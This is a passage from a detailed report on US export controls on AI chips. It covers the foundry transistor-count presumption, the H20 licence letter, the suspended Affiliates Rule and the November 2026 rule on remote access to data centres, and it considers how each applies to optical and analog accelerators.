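The presumption applies, and the company's datasheet cannot overcome it, because Singapore is in neither of the eligible country groups and the company is not on the approved list. The simple transistor estimate is also too high to overcome it. The foundry can count the transistors with the layout software. If the count is 27 billion, the foundry can package the chip in Taiwan and attest to the lower figure. If it is 33 billion, the foundry needs a licence, even though the chip is below the performance thresholds. A British company with the same design could become an authorised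 designer and supply a datasheet.

The next customer, a start-up, orders an analog accelerator with 5 billion transistors on a 16-nanometre process. The presumption covers "logic" chips, but the rule doesn't define "logic", so the designer could argue that a chip that multiplies with electrical currents isn't a logic chip. But nearly all such chips also contain digital control circuits, so a careful foundry would apply the presumption.

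If the foundry or an approved OSAT packages this chip, the presumption is easy to overcome because 5 billion transistors is far below the limit. Nobody has to decide the chip's bit length or how many multiply-accumulates it performs, so in this respect the transistor count suits unconventional hardware better than TPP does.

If the start-up wants bare dies so that it can add its own memory material or optical parts in a laboratory, neither the foundry nor an approved OSAT packages the chip, and only the designer route remains. An eligible designer must state a TPP and a performance density for a chip that may have no clear value for either. A designer in Singapore that isn't on the approved list cannot use that route, so the foundry has to treat a small experimental chip as if it were a data-centre processor.

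The presumption does not apply to an optical or in-memory chip made on a planar 28-nanometre process. The foundry needs no attestation and files no quarterly report, even for a designer it does not know. It still has to check the chip's actual performance against 3A090 and the customer against the Entity List, and to follow up any red flags. The exclusion makes sense for ordinary digital designs, because an AI processor made on such an old process would use far more power than its rivals, but the node is a weaker sign of what optical and analog designs can do.

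Many optical processors combine dies made on old and new processes in one package. If a 28-nanometre optical die sits on a 12-nanometre digital one, the presumption applies to the 12-nanometre die, and only its transistors count. A package like Lightmatter's, with about 50 billion transistors, would have too many for the foundry and OSAT routes if most of them are in the 12-nanometre dies. An authorised designer could still overcome the presumption with a datasheet showing the package's low TPP.

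### Novel accelerators and the first approved list

The first list of approved designers consists mostly of large, established companies. A few of them work on novel accelerators as a small part of their business. Intel developed the Loihi spiking research chips, and IBM has built brain-inspired processors and analog in-memory chips. The list also includes Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized processors, but those are digital and perform far above the 3A090 thresholds.

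No company that specialises in optical, analog or spiking accelerators, such as Lightmatter, is on the list. (Analog Devices is, but it mainly sells chips for handling signals and power.) The selection criteria probably excluded these companies, because the Bureau of Industry and Security looked for a long history of buying advanced chips and a record of complying with export controls, and a young company has little of either. The list of OSATs is more helpful to such firms because it includes Fabrinet, which specialises in assembling optical components.

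It is not entirely clear whether a maker of low-performance accelerators can apply to join the list. BIS's explanation refers to designers that plan to produce chips covered by 3A090.a, and many novel accelerators would never be covered. The regulation itself requires only that an applicant has designed chips or has credible plans to do so. The regulation should prevail, but a small company reading the explanation might conclude that it cannot apply.

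### Objections from the chip industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 per cent of the US chip industry by revenue, sent BIS its objections to this rule in March 2025. It accepted that export controls were necessary, but argued that the rule covered many chips that posed no danger.

The association's broadest request was to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be used for training AI. BIS had already said it worried that an OSAT could combine modest dies into a powerful package, so the association also offered a narrower version that would exempt these chips only if they had neither HBM nor fast links between dies. The narrower version is easier to defend. With the H200's TPP per transistor, a chip with just under 10 billion transistors would have a TPP of almost 2,000 and could meet 3A090.a,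 but without fast memory or links it would be a poor building block for a training cluster. Either version would have freed the 16-nanometre analog chip from the presumption, though the narrower one only if the chip had neither.

The association also asked for an exemption for multi-project wafers, which combine several customers' designs on one wafer so that the customers can share the cost of a prototype. Each customer typically gets a few hundred dies, often unpackaged. The rule accepts the foundry's own transistor count only if the foundry also packages the chip. The association proposed accepting the foundry's count anyway or, failing that, exempting up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer on each production run.

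This matters a great deal for novel accelerators, since start-ups and universities usually make their first chips this way. Six hundred small dies are far too few for a large AI system, so a single run poses little security risk. However, the proposed cap would apply to each run separately, so a buyer could accumulate dies over time through repeated orders, which an annual cap would limit.

Some objections concerned the mechanics of the rule. A foundry that relies on an OSAT's attestation must have it before shipping the wafers, but the OSAT is supposed to attest to a finished package, which doesn't exist yet. The association pointed out that the OSAT can only describe the planned package, using details it needs from the foundry. BIS trusts approved OSATs because it has vetted them, which is a reason to expect them to be honest, but they still can't count the transistors in a package they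 haven't built.

The association also wanted BIS to exclude "dummy" transistors, which do no computing but keep the surface of the wafer even during manufacture. BIS's instructions for the layout software mention "both active and passive" transistors, which may or may not include dummies. The distinction does not affect the simple estimate, which assumes that the whole die is full. The association also asked BIS to exempt chips that a foundry makes to test its own process, to extend a company's approval to its subsidiaries, and to keep firms that only test chips off the OSAT list, since they cannot verify a transistor count.

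BIS expected the rule to lead to 375 additional licence applications a year. It also estimated that the 1,704 new requests and reports would take 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. That is hard to believe for a submission that includes the vetting form, because a foundry has to investigate a customer's ownership and management to complete the form honestly. The association called the burden on each multi-project wafer "substantial" but gave no figure.

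The rule may also affect which process designers choose. An analog start-up that would do almost as well at 22 nanometres as at 16 can avoid the presumption by choosing a planar 22-nanometre process. This would save it paperwork, but BIS would receive no information about its chips.

### The deadline for authorised designers

BIS meant authorised designer status to be temporary. Until 13 April 2026, any company that met the conditions on location and reporting could hold it. After that date, a company would also have to apply for the approved list, and would lose its authorised status 180 days after applying.

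Six days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed it to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to bring in 75 more applications, which are submitted as requests for advisory opinions, and to produce 20 more approved designers. The amendment changed nothing else in the presumption, so it did not address the industry's other objections.

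The postponement let designers that no official had reviewed vouch for their own chips for longer. It also kept a backlog at BIS from cutting honest designers off from foundries.

The 180-day limit gives companies an odd incentive to apply late, because it runs from the date of the application. A company that applies on 31 December 2026 would keep its status until late June 2027. But if a company applied in March 2026 and is still waiting for an answer when the deadline passes, the rule, read literally, would end its status immediately. BIS may not intend this, but the amendment doesn't protect early applicants.

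### The dispute over enforcement

The presumption classifies a chip, but a separate provision determines where a chip in that class needs a licence. BIS had created the worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a a few days earlier in the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for controlling AI chips in every country. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

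In the Senate Banking Committee's letter of 17 July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that if BIS doesn't enforce the worldwide requirement, a foundry could ship a chip without a licence to an unknown company in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore, even when it presumes that the chip is in 3A090.a. She argued that this put the United States back in the position that had let Huawei obtain its dies.

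The comparison is only partly right. Sophgo was a Chinese company, and older rules still required a licence for 3A090.a chips going to China, so under the presumption the same order would need a licence unless the finished package had fewer transistors than the limit. The gap concerned front companies outside China whose Chinese connections the foundry didn't know about. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, testified in July 2026 that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls. According to Warren, he would not confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement, which would apply whether or not anyone had uncovered the front.

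One could also argue that the requirement had never lapsed. BIS had announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but had not formally removed it from the regulations. In its February 2025 correction, BIS had also given chips under the presumption their own compliance date of 31 January 2025 for the worldwide requirement. A foundry that relied on the announcement was therefore taking a risk. But the correction placed the requirement in the provision created by the AI Diffusion Rule, so a foundry could not tell from the text alone how much the announcement covered.

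Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reports that two senators, one from each party, asked the administration in June 2026 to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. On 31 May, BIS had issued guidance confirming that sales of advanced chips to such subsidiaries needed a licence. Neither that guidance nor the answers to common questions that BIS posted on 17 June covered the foundry due diligence rule. Warren noted that BIS had first posted the answers under a file name beginning with "fdd", the rule's usual abbreviation, and later changed it. The original file name is weak evidence that someone had planned guidance on the rule.

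John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Kessler on 6 August. He supported dropping the AI Diffusion Rule and asked BIS to make clear that the foundry rule remained in effect. BIS could do so through guidance, or it could formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and OSATs. Alper, reporting for Reuters, received no comment from the Commerce Department or TSMC.

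The two letters give different impressions of how well the rule has worked. Warren cited a press report that the gap "may be allowing an unknown number" of advanced chips to reach Beijing. Moolenaar wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect. Both can be true, because a foundry could comply fully and still accept a false datasheet from an authorised designer. Neither letter identifies a shipment that was diverted after January 2025.

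BIS has not published the foundries' quarterly reports and vetting forms, which would be the best evidence. Warren asked for all of them, and Moolenaar asked whether BIS had found any diversion caused by companies ignoring the rule. In November 2026 BIS changed the rule and closed two of the three routes to some designers.

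## 2025 and 2026: letters on single products and the rule on affiliates

The foundry presumption applies to every manufacturer of advanced logic chips, but BIS can also control a single product by sending its maker an "is informed" notice, as it did for AI chips from Nvidia and AMD in 2022 and again in 2025. In September 2025 it extended the Entity List to any foreign company at least half owned by listed organisations. Both methods leave the performance thresholds unchanged and are easy to undo. Within months of acting in 2025, the government had begun licensing the chips and had suspended the ownership rule.

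### The letters of August 2022

Fortune (2022) reports that on 31 August 2022 Nvidia and AMD disclosed new restrictions on selling their high-end AI chips to China and Russia. The letter Nvidia received covered the A100 and the forthcoming H100, and the company warned it could lose up to $400 million in sales. The letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips, according to the filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*.

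The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) says the 2022 letters were based on the control on military end uses and notes that BIS rarely sends such letters. The control list had no entry for advanced AI chips at the time. About five weeks later, BIS created 3A090, which bound every seller, and Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay below its thresholds. The letters had in effect imposed the public rule early on the companies that received them, so any competitor without a letter had only a brief advantage.

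### The H20 letter

On 9 April 2025, the government informed Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China and the other D:5 countries, or to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there. On 14 April, it added that the requirement would last indefinitely (Nvidia, 2025).

The H20 was just below the thresholds in 3A090.b, with a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9. It would have been controlled if it had run about 1.4 per cent faster, or if its die had been 740 square millimetres instead of 814.

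The letter used different criteria, covering the H20 and any other circuit "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Memory bandwidth is how fast a processor reads and writes its memory, and interconnect bandwidth is how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H200's TPP, but it has the same interconnect bandwidth and a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 4,800 for the H200.

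This matters because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read that about 57 times a second and an H200 about 69 times, which limits how many tokens each can produce for a single user. Each token takes roughly 140 billion operations. The H20 can do the arithmetic for more than 2,000 tokens a second, so most of its computing capacity is idle when it serves one user.

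Arithmetic speed matters more when a chip serves dozens of users at once, because the chip reads the parameters once for all of them, and it matters even more in training. The H20 was therefore weak for training but good for running finished models, a difference that TPP doesn't capture.

Nvidia's filing gives no formula for combining the two bandwidths. The letter itself may contain one, but another chip designer couldn't work out from the public wording which products were safe to sell.

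The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would be used in a supercomputer in China or diverted to one. The supercomputer rule of October 2022 already required a licence for that use, but only if the seller knew about it. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a group that believed Tencent had "very likely" breached the existing rule by installing H20s in a facility for training a large model. The group also suspected a breach in the supercomputer that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. These accusations are not official findings, but they are plausible on size alone, since about 4,500 H20s reach the rule's 32-bit threshold. After the letter, BIS no longer had to show that Nvidia knew a customer would use the chips in a supercomputer.

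### The cost and the reversal

Nvidia first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, about a tenth of the quarter's revenue, and Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the same quarter. The controls also covered AMD's MI308, according to Fortune (2025).

*Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (heise online, 2025) notes that Chinese orders for the H20 had risen earlier in the year, before the restriction, partly because of demand for DeepSeek's models and perhaps also because buyers expected a ban.

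The government began granting H20 licences in July 2025. In August the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15 per cent of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reports that later that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had published no regulation to put this into effect. Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to China that quarter. By late October its sales under the licences were only about $50 million, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025).

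In January 2026, BIS made the more powerful H200 eligible for case-by-case review. The licences require an inspection in the United States, so each chip first enters the country and incurs a 25 per cent tariff, which Nvidia (2026) said it could not pass on to customers. China's government also restricted purchases of the H200. In the quarter to July 2026, shipments to China of Hopper data-centre chips, the generation that includes the H20 and the H200, brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

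These sales rose to $2.4 billion in the following quarter and then stopped. On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data-centre products to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason, and that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nothing public indicates that BIS has withdrawn the H20 letter, so an H20 for China presumably still needs a licence, which BIS can grant.

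### What a letter about an optical chip would require

BIS could restrict an optical or analog chip in this way without a TPP, because a letter can name the product. BIS would need to know that the product exists and who makes it, and it would have to find an unacceptable risk that the chip would end up in a use that one of the catch-all rules covers.

A start-up that has built a few hundred analog boards gets much less publicity than Nvidia and its customers. The start-up has no general duty to tell BIS about an unlisted chip, and the foundry reports omit chips made on old planar processes. BIS would have to rely on scientific papers, company announcements, classification requests and intelligence. Many designers of novel accelerators publish their results, so finding the products is probably feasible if someone in the government is looking for them.

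The supercomputer rule, which BIS used to justify the H20 letter, would be hard to apply to accelerators that calculate only at 8 bits. They add nothing to a supercomputer's official size, so BIS would need to expect the machine's conventional processors to reach the threshold. The military grounds used in 2022 are simpler, because a tender from a Chinese army laboratory could be enough whatever the size of the computer. BIS published no evidence for its finding on the H20, so outsiders cannot tell how much evidence it needs in practice.

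Describing equivalent products would be harder, but if a letter names only one model, the maker can release a slightly different one. The H20's criteria would not help much with an analog in-memory chip, because the chip keeps parameters in the cells that do the multiplying. Very little data travels between memory and processor, so low memory bandwidth may be a sign that the design works well. For optical hardware, the interconnect criterion could instead cover too much, including chips that have very fast optical links but do little computation.

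BIS could instead measure how quickly a board runs a standard AI model and how much energy it uses. That would require a working board, the software for it, and perhaps the maker's cooperation.

A letter takes effect as soon as the company receives it, which helps when a shipment is about to leave. Writing a new control-list entry for a technology that is still changing could take much longer, and the entry might soon be out of date.

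The public learned of the H20 letter because Nvidia is a listed company and had to warn investors about the expected loss. A private start-up would have no such duty, so BIS may already have sent letters about unconventional chips without the public knowing. The licences that follow are normally confidential too. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) disclosed on 19 November that applicants had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Some approvals were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Department of War lists as Chinese military companies. Three months earlier, Nvidia had described its H200 licences in a filing as covering "small amounts". Later approvals and AMD's share may explain part of the difference, but outsiders could not have noticed it without the committee's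 disclosure.

BIS limited the unfairness between competitors in 2022 and 2025 by sending letters to both Nvidia and AMD. That is practical when two US companies dominate a market, but less practical for optical and analog computing, where the suppliers include many start-ups and university laboratories. A supplier that BIS missed could take customers from a rival that had received a letter. Chinese suppliers of similar hardware could take those customers even if BIS missed no one.

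Officials can also reverse a letter quietly, because it isn't based on a published rule. This is useful if they have misjudged a product, but they may also do it as part of a trade negotiation, as happened with the H20. That uncertainty would hurt a start-up more than it hurt Nvidia, since the start-up might lose its only export product. Letters therefore suit a single product with a worrying buyer, and BIS would struggle to control a whole class of hardware with them.

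### The Affiliates Rule

A letter to a seller does not stop a listed organisation from buying other goods through a company it owns. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed that company too, the organisation could set up another. *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, took effect on 29 September 2025. It extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations together owned at least 50 per cent. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury's sanctions rules and also applied it to companies owned by listed military end users and some sanctioned persons.

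BIS explained how to add up ownership with an example, which could describe a photonics company with two listed shareholders:

| Shareholder | Stake | Goods that need a licence | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed university | 35% | All items subject to the EAR | Presumption of denial |
| Listed chip designer | 15% | Items on the control list | Case by case |

The stakes add up to exactly 50 per cent, so the rule covers the photonics company even though neither shareholder owns half of it. The stricter terms apply regardless of which shareholder has the larger stake. A US seller of an EAR99 optical board would therefore need a licence and should expect a refusal. Under the chip designer's terms alone, the board would not need a licence.

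If the photonics company owns half of a software company, the rule covers the software company too, even though the two listed shareholders' combined economic interest in it is only 25 per cent (50 per cent of 50 per cent). But if the listed shareholders together held 49 per cent of the photonics company, those stakes would not bring it or its wholly owned subsidiaries under the rule.

A listed organisation could therefore avoid the rule by selling a small part of its stake. BIS warned that a significant minority holding or shared board members would be a red flag, and it could still list such a company by name. It also asked for comments on whether to lower the threshold.

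The rule could also cover foreign-made chips. If one of a company's owners had a footnote 4 entry, the foreign direct product rule for that footnote extended to the company. An optical chip made in Taiwan with US equipment could then need a licence even if the buyer itself was not on any list.

### When the seller cannot find the owners

If a seller knew that its customer had a listed owner, it had to find out the size of the stake. If it could not, the new Red Flag 29 required it to apply for a licence on the terms that applied to the listed owner, unless an exception was available. The application had to name the listed owners and describe how the seller had tried to determine their stakes. If officials then found that the listed owners held less than 50 per cent in total, they would return the application because no licence was necessary.

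Liability was strict, so a seller that had found no listed owner still committed a violation if it shipped without a licence and listed organisations did own half of the buyer. Its lack of knowledge could only reduce the penalty. The rule was much more demanding than the ordinary customer guidance, which lets a company accept what a buyer says unless something looks suspicious. A small maker of accelerators probably had to pay a data company to trace the ownership of each new customer, though private Chinese companies may disclose very little.

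BIS did not estimate how many companies the rule added, but The Wire China's count of more than 20,000 gives an idea of the scale. BIS acknowledged that the government's combined screening list would no longer name every restricted company. It still expected only 175 more licence applications a year for affiliates of Entity List organisations, or roughly one for every hundred companies in The Wire China's count. Perhaps most of these companies buy little that is subject to the EAR. Many exporters would probably also drop a doubtful customer instead of applying, and those lost sales would not appear in BIS's figures.

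Under the rule, BIS would not have had to list Inspur's majority-owned subsidiaries one at a time. The rule would have made less difference in other well-known cases. Central South CAD Center, Cadence's customer, was NUDT under another name, not a company that NUDT owned. There is also no public evidence that Huawei owned half of Sophgo.

### Suspension under the trade agreement

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. ArentFox Schiff notes that the Treasury Secretary, not the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced its suspension, in a television interview on 30 October 2025. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) then suspended the rule for one year from 10 November.

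The suspension was part of a trade agreement. Egan, Fisch and colleagues explain in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that China agreed in return to suspend its new export controls on rare earths and related measures for the same period. They add that the suspension of the rule also freed affiliates of listed organisations outside China, which had nothing to do with the agreement. BIS had concluded in September that the old standard did not adequately protect national security, and gave no sign of having changed its view. The government apparently considered China's concession on rare earths worth the risk.

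The rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026. Days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension by two months. China made a matching extension, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributes to the eighth round of trade talks with the United States.

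The extension is ambiguous about whether the suspension covers 10 January 2027. The suspension runs "through" that date in the summary but "until" that date in the paragraph on dates. A careful exporter would assume that the rule could apply that day.

### Whom an exporter must screen today

During the suspension, Entity List restrictions apply to the organisations on the list and to branches that are not legally separate from them, according to Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* (2025). The table shows how this affects an EAR99 optical board if the listed organisation's entry covers all items subject to the EAR.

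| Buyer | During the suspension | If the rule returns |
|---|---|---|
| Listed organisation | Licence | Licence |
| Its branch in the same country | Licence | Licence |
| Its unlisted branch in another country | Licence only if the board is for the listed organisation | Licence |
| Unlisted company, 50% or more listed ownership | No licence on ownership grounds | Licence |
| Unlisted company, 49% listed ownership | No licence on ownership grounds | No automatic licence, but a red flag |
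| Unlisted company, size of listed stake unknown | No licence on ownership grounds | Establish the stake or apply |

An exporter must therefore check the buyer, any intermediary, the final recipient and the end user against BIS's lists, including known aliases and addresses. It must also consider whether an unlisted subsidiary is buying for its listed parent, because the parent's licence requirement then applies. Kharon, a company that sells screening data, notes that BIS continues to act against shell and front companies during the suspension. The Treasury's 50 per cent rule for sanctioned owners remains in force, so US companies must still consider ownership.

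Orders with long delivery times need more care because the law that applies is the one in force on the day of export, not the day the parties sign the contract. A start-up that agrees in December 2026 to deliver forty optical boards in March should find out now who owns the buyer, since the sale may need a licence by the time the boards are ready.

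## November 2026: remote access and narrower exemptions for foundries

Before November 2026, a Chinese AI firm that could not get an H200 without a licence could rent one over the internet in someone else's data centre in Malaysia. An interim final rule that BIS put into force on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for large arrangements of this kind. The rule also makes it harder for foundries to ship advanced logic chips for designers in China, much of South-East Asia and several other places.

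The data-centre control does not cover hardware below the performance thresholds, but the foundry change affects some of it, including chips far too slow to matter for AI.

### Why renting needed no licence

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the company operates elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed this in May. This requirement did not apply to a Malaysian-owned data centre, whoever its customers were.

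BIS also did not treat the rental itself as an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR. A customer who runs a job on a remote machine receives the results but no hardware, and normally no controlled software or technology.

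Large businesses grew on this basis. One was Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-East Asia. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes it as the kind of company the United States wants to stop. Singapore and the United States are both investigating Megaspeed for possible violations of their laws.

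### The 12 million threshold

The new section 744.24 requires a licence if a supplier has knowledge that advanced chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from Macau or D:5 countries a "significant" volume of computing power. A company is from one of these places if its headquarters or ultimate parent is there. Morrison Foerster and Wiley both define "significant" as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Officials review applications case by case.

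Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H200, so the threshold works out at roughly 760 chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

TPP is a speed, so the threshold limits how much capacity a customer can use at once but not how long they can use it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800. The H800 matches the H100 in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. At the same efficiency, 760 chips would take about five months. An operator just below the threshold could therefore help a Chinese customer train a model of that size, but the much larger training runs behind today's leading models would take far too long.

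The chipmaker may know little about who will use the data centre. The operator knows its tenants, but a tenant may be reselling capacity, and the control also covers indirect access. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore expects data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Sellers of listed chips must do much of this work even while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, though the test is where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, not whether listed organisations own half the customer.

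### Linked sites and later changes of use

The capacity of "linked data centers" counts together toward the threshold if the sites are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster. Suppose an operator provides a Chinese customer with 300 H100s at each of three sites. Each site supplies a TPP of about 4.7 million, well below the threshold, but if the sites are linked, the total is about 14.2 million and the control applies. The firm suggests that operators consider keeping the computing they sell to companies from Macau and D:5 countries separate from the rest.

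It is less clear how to count computing power rented to several customers. If an operator rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, each has about 7.9 million TPP, but together they have 15.8 million. Wiley describes the threshold as applying to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". A careful operator would add the two together. Morrison Foerster lists how to aggregate computing power as a key issue for public comments.

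The control also applies to chips that are already abroad. Under the EAR, a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country is a transfer, which can need a licence as an export can. A data centre that bought its H100s to serve Malaysian banks would therefore need a licence before making 800 of them available to a Chinese company, even if it had bought the chips second-hand. The original exporter would not have broken this rule unless it knew of the plan when it shipped the chips.

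The control still covers the chips after they are built into a foreign-made server. Re-exporters cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with little US content if they know of a use that section 744.24 restricts.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions".

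BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the posts a social network shows a user, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security. These systems run on much the same chips as language models, so an operator may find it hard to tell whether a tenant is keeping to the exception. A company such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok and also develops language models, has uses for the chips both within and outside the exception.

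### No backstop for unlisted hardware

Section 744.24 is an end-use control, but it depends on the performance of each chip. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory), the computers in 4A090 that contain such chips, equivalent products in a few other entries, and related software and technology. It does not cover 3A991 or EAR99 goods.

If a Chinese cloud company used 30,000 optical accelerators in Malaysia, each with a TPP of 800, their combined TPP of 24 million would be twice the new threshold. Nobody would need a licence under section 744.24, whether the company owned the accelerators or rented them from a Malaysian operator.

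The gap also covers ordinary hardware such as Nvidia's H20. About 5,070 H20s reach a TPP of 12 million, but 3A090 does not cover the chip, and the 2025 letter, as Nvidia described it, did not cover sales to Malaysian companies. On that description, a Malaysian-owned data centre could install H20s for Chinese customers without a licence under either the letter or the new rule. The supercomputer rule would not apply, because the machine would be outside China.

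This was probably deliberate. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" on shipping advanced chips, and intended it to make renting such a chip as difficult as buying one. If it had also covered everything in 3A991, data-centre operators would have had to count ordinary processors that a Chinese customer can buy freely at home. The control still makes unlisted accelerators somewhat more attractive to operators with Chinese customers, provided those chips can handle the workload.

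### Fewer ways out of the foundry presumption

The rule also changes the presumption that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a. Until November, a foundry or approved packaging company could overcome that presumption for a designer in any country by attesting that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Smaller designers without approved status were the main users of these two routes, 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report for South Korea's Electronic Times.

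BIS has closed both routes to designers that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil or a country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise national security and missile technology concerns, such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. These designers can now use only approved or authorised status, and many of them cannot get authorised status.

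| Designer and parent based in | Approved status | Authorised status | Transistor count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain or Taiwan | Possible | Possible | Accepted |
| The Philippines | Possible | No | Accepted |
| Singapore or Vietnam | Possible | No | No longer accepted |
| China | No | No | No longer accepted |

According to 이, the change targets Chinese investors who set up front companies in South-East Asia and order chips with transistor counts just below the limit. But Chinese designers could also use the old test openly for harmless products. A Chinese company that orders a 12-nanometre processor for cars from a foreign foundry can no longer overcome the presumption, however small the chip.

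The rule formally removed the disputed worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a, along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which settled the dispute. Licence requirements now depend on a list of destinations, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to it after consulting other officials. This fills the gap Senator Warren described for unknown companies in Malaysia and Singapore. A front company in the Philippines could still rely on a transistor count, and its location would not trigger a licence requirement, so the foundry would have to discover the Chinese owner.

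### A slow chip from Singapore and a faster one from China

Suppose a Singapore start-up designs an analog accelerator with 5 billion transistors and a TPP of 50, and a foundry in Taiwan makes it on a 16-nanometre process. Before 19 November, the foundry could package the chip, attest to the transistor count and ship it. Now, unless the start-up joins the approved list, the foundry must presume that the chip is a data-centre processor, whatever its transistor count, and get a licence to send it to Singapore. The chip's low TPP doesn't change this, because the start-up cannot vouch for it.

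The start-up could apply for approval, but it may have to wait months and may not qualify. The foundry could apply for a licence, but it may not think a few hundred chips are worth the effort. If the start-up belonged to a US company, the chips could go to Singapore without a licence, subject to reports to BIS. The start-up therefore has more reason than before to move to an older planar process.

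Now suppose a Chinese company orders an in-memory accelerator with a TPP of 1,000 on a planar 28-nanometre process from the same foundry. The November rule did not extend the presumption to that process. If the foundry finds no problems in its usual checks, it can ship the chip to China without a licence, although the chip has twenty times the TPP of the one from Singapore. Among analog and optical designers, the burden of the change falls mostly on companies that chose a newer process for their control circuits.

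South Korean companies also expect to lose business. Six of the 24 packaging companies on the first approved list are Korean, including Samsung Electronics, Doosan Tesna and Nepes. Their attestations no longer help designers in the affected countries, and 이 also reports concern about orders for Samsung's foundry.

### Was the earlier business lawful?

In the rule, BIS also commented on whether data centres that had already served Chinese companies had done so legally. Morrison Foerster calls these comments "significant but contestable". Operators can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions. Wiley concludes that before this rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access, and Garekar also reports that serving companies such as Alibaba and Tencent had not been illegal.

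The opinions are a good defence for providing the service, but not necessarily for exporting every chip used to provide it. Shipping a processor to Malaysia was always an export. If the data centre secretly belonged to a Chinese company, the seller had needed a licence since 2023, and if the seller knew that a military intelligence agency would use the processor, another catch-all control could apply. Whether the chips were exported legally therefore probably depends on the data centre.

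The dispute matters now because an operator that applies for a licence by February will have to describe its existing customers. If BIS considers the earlier service unlawful, the application could become evidence against the operator. If the operator doesn't apply and keeps serving those customers, it risks losing its supply of new chips.

### Reactions and comments

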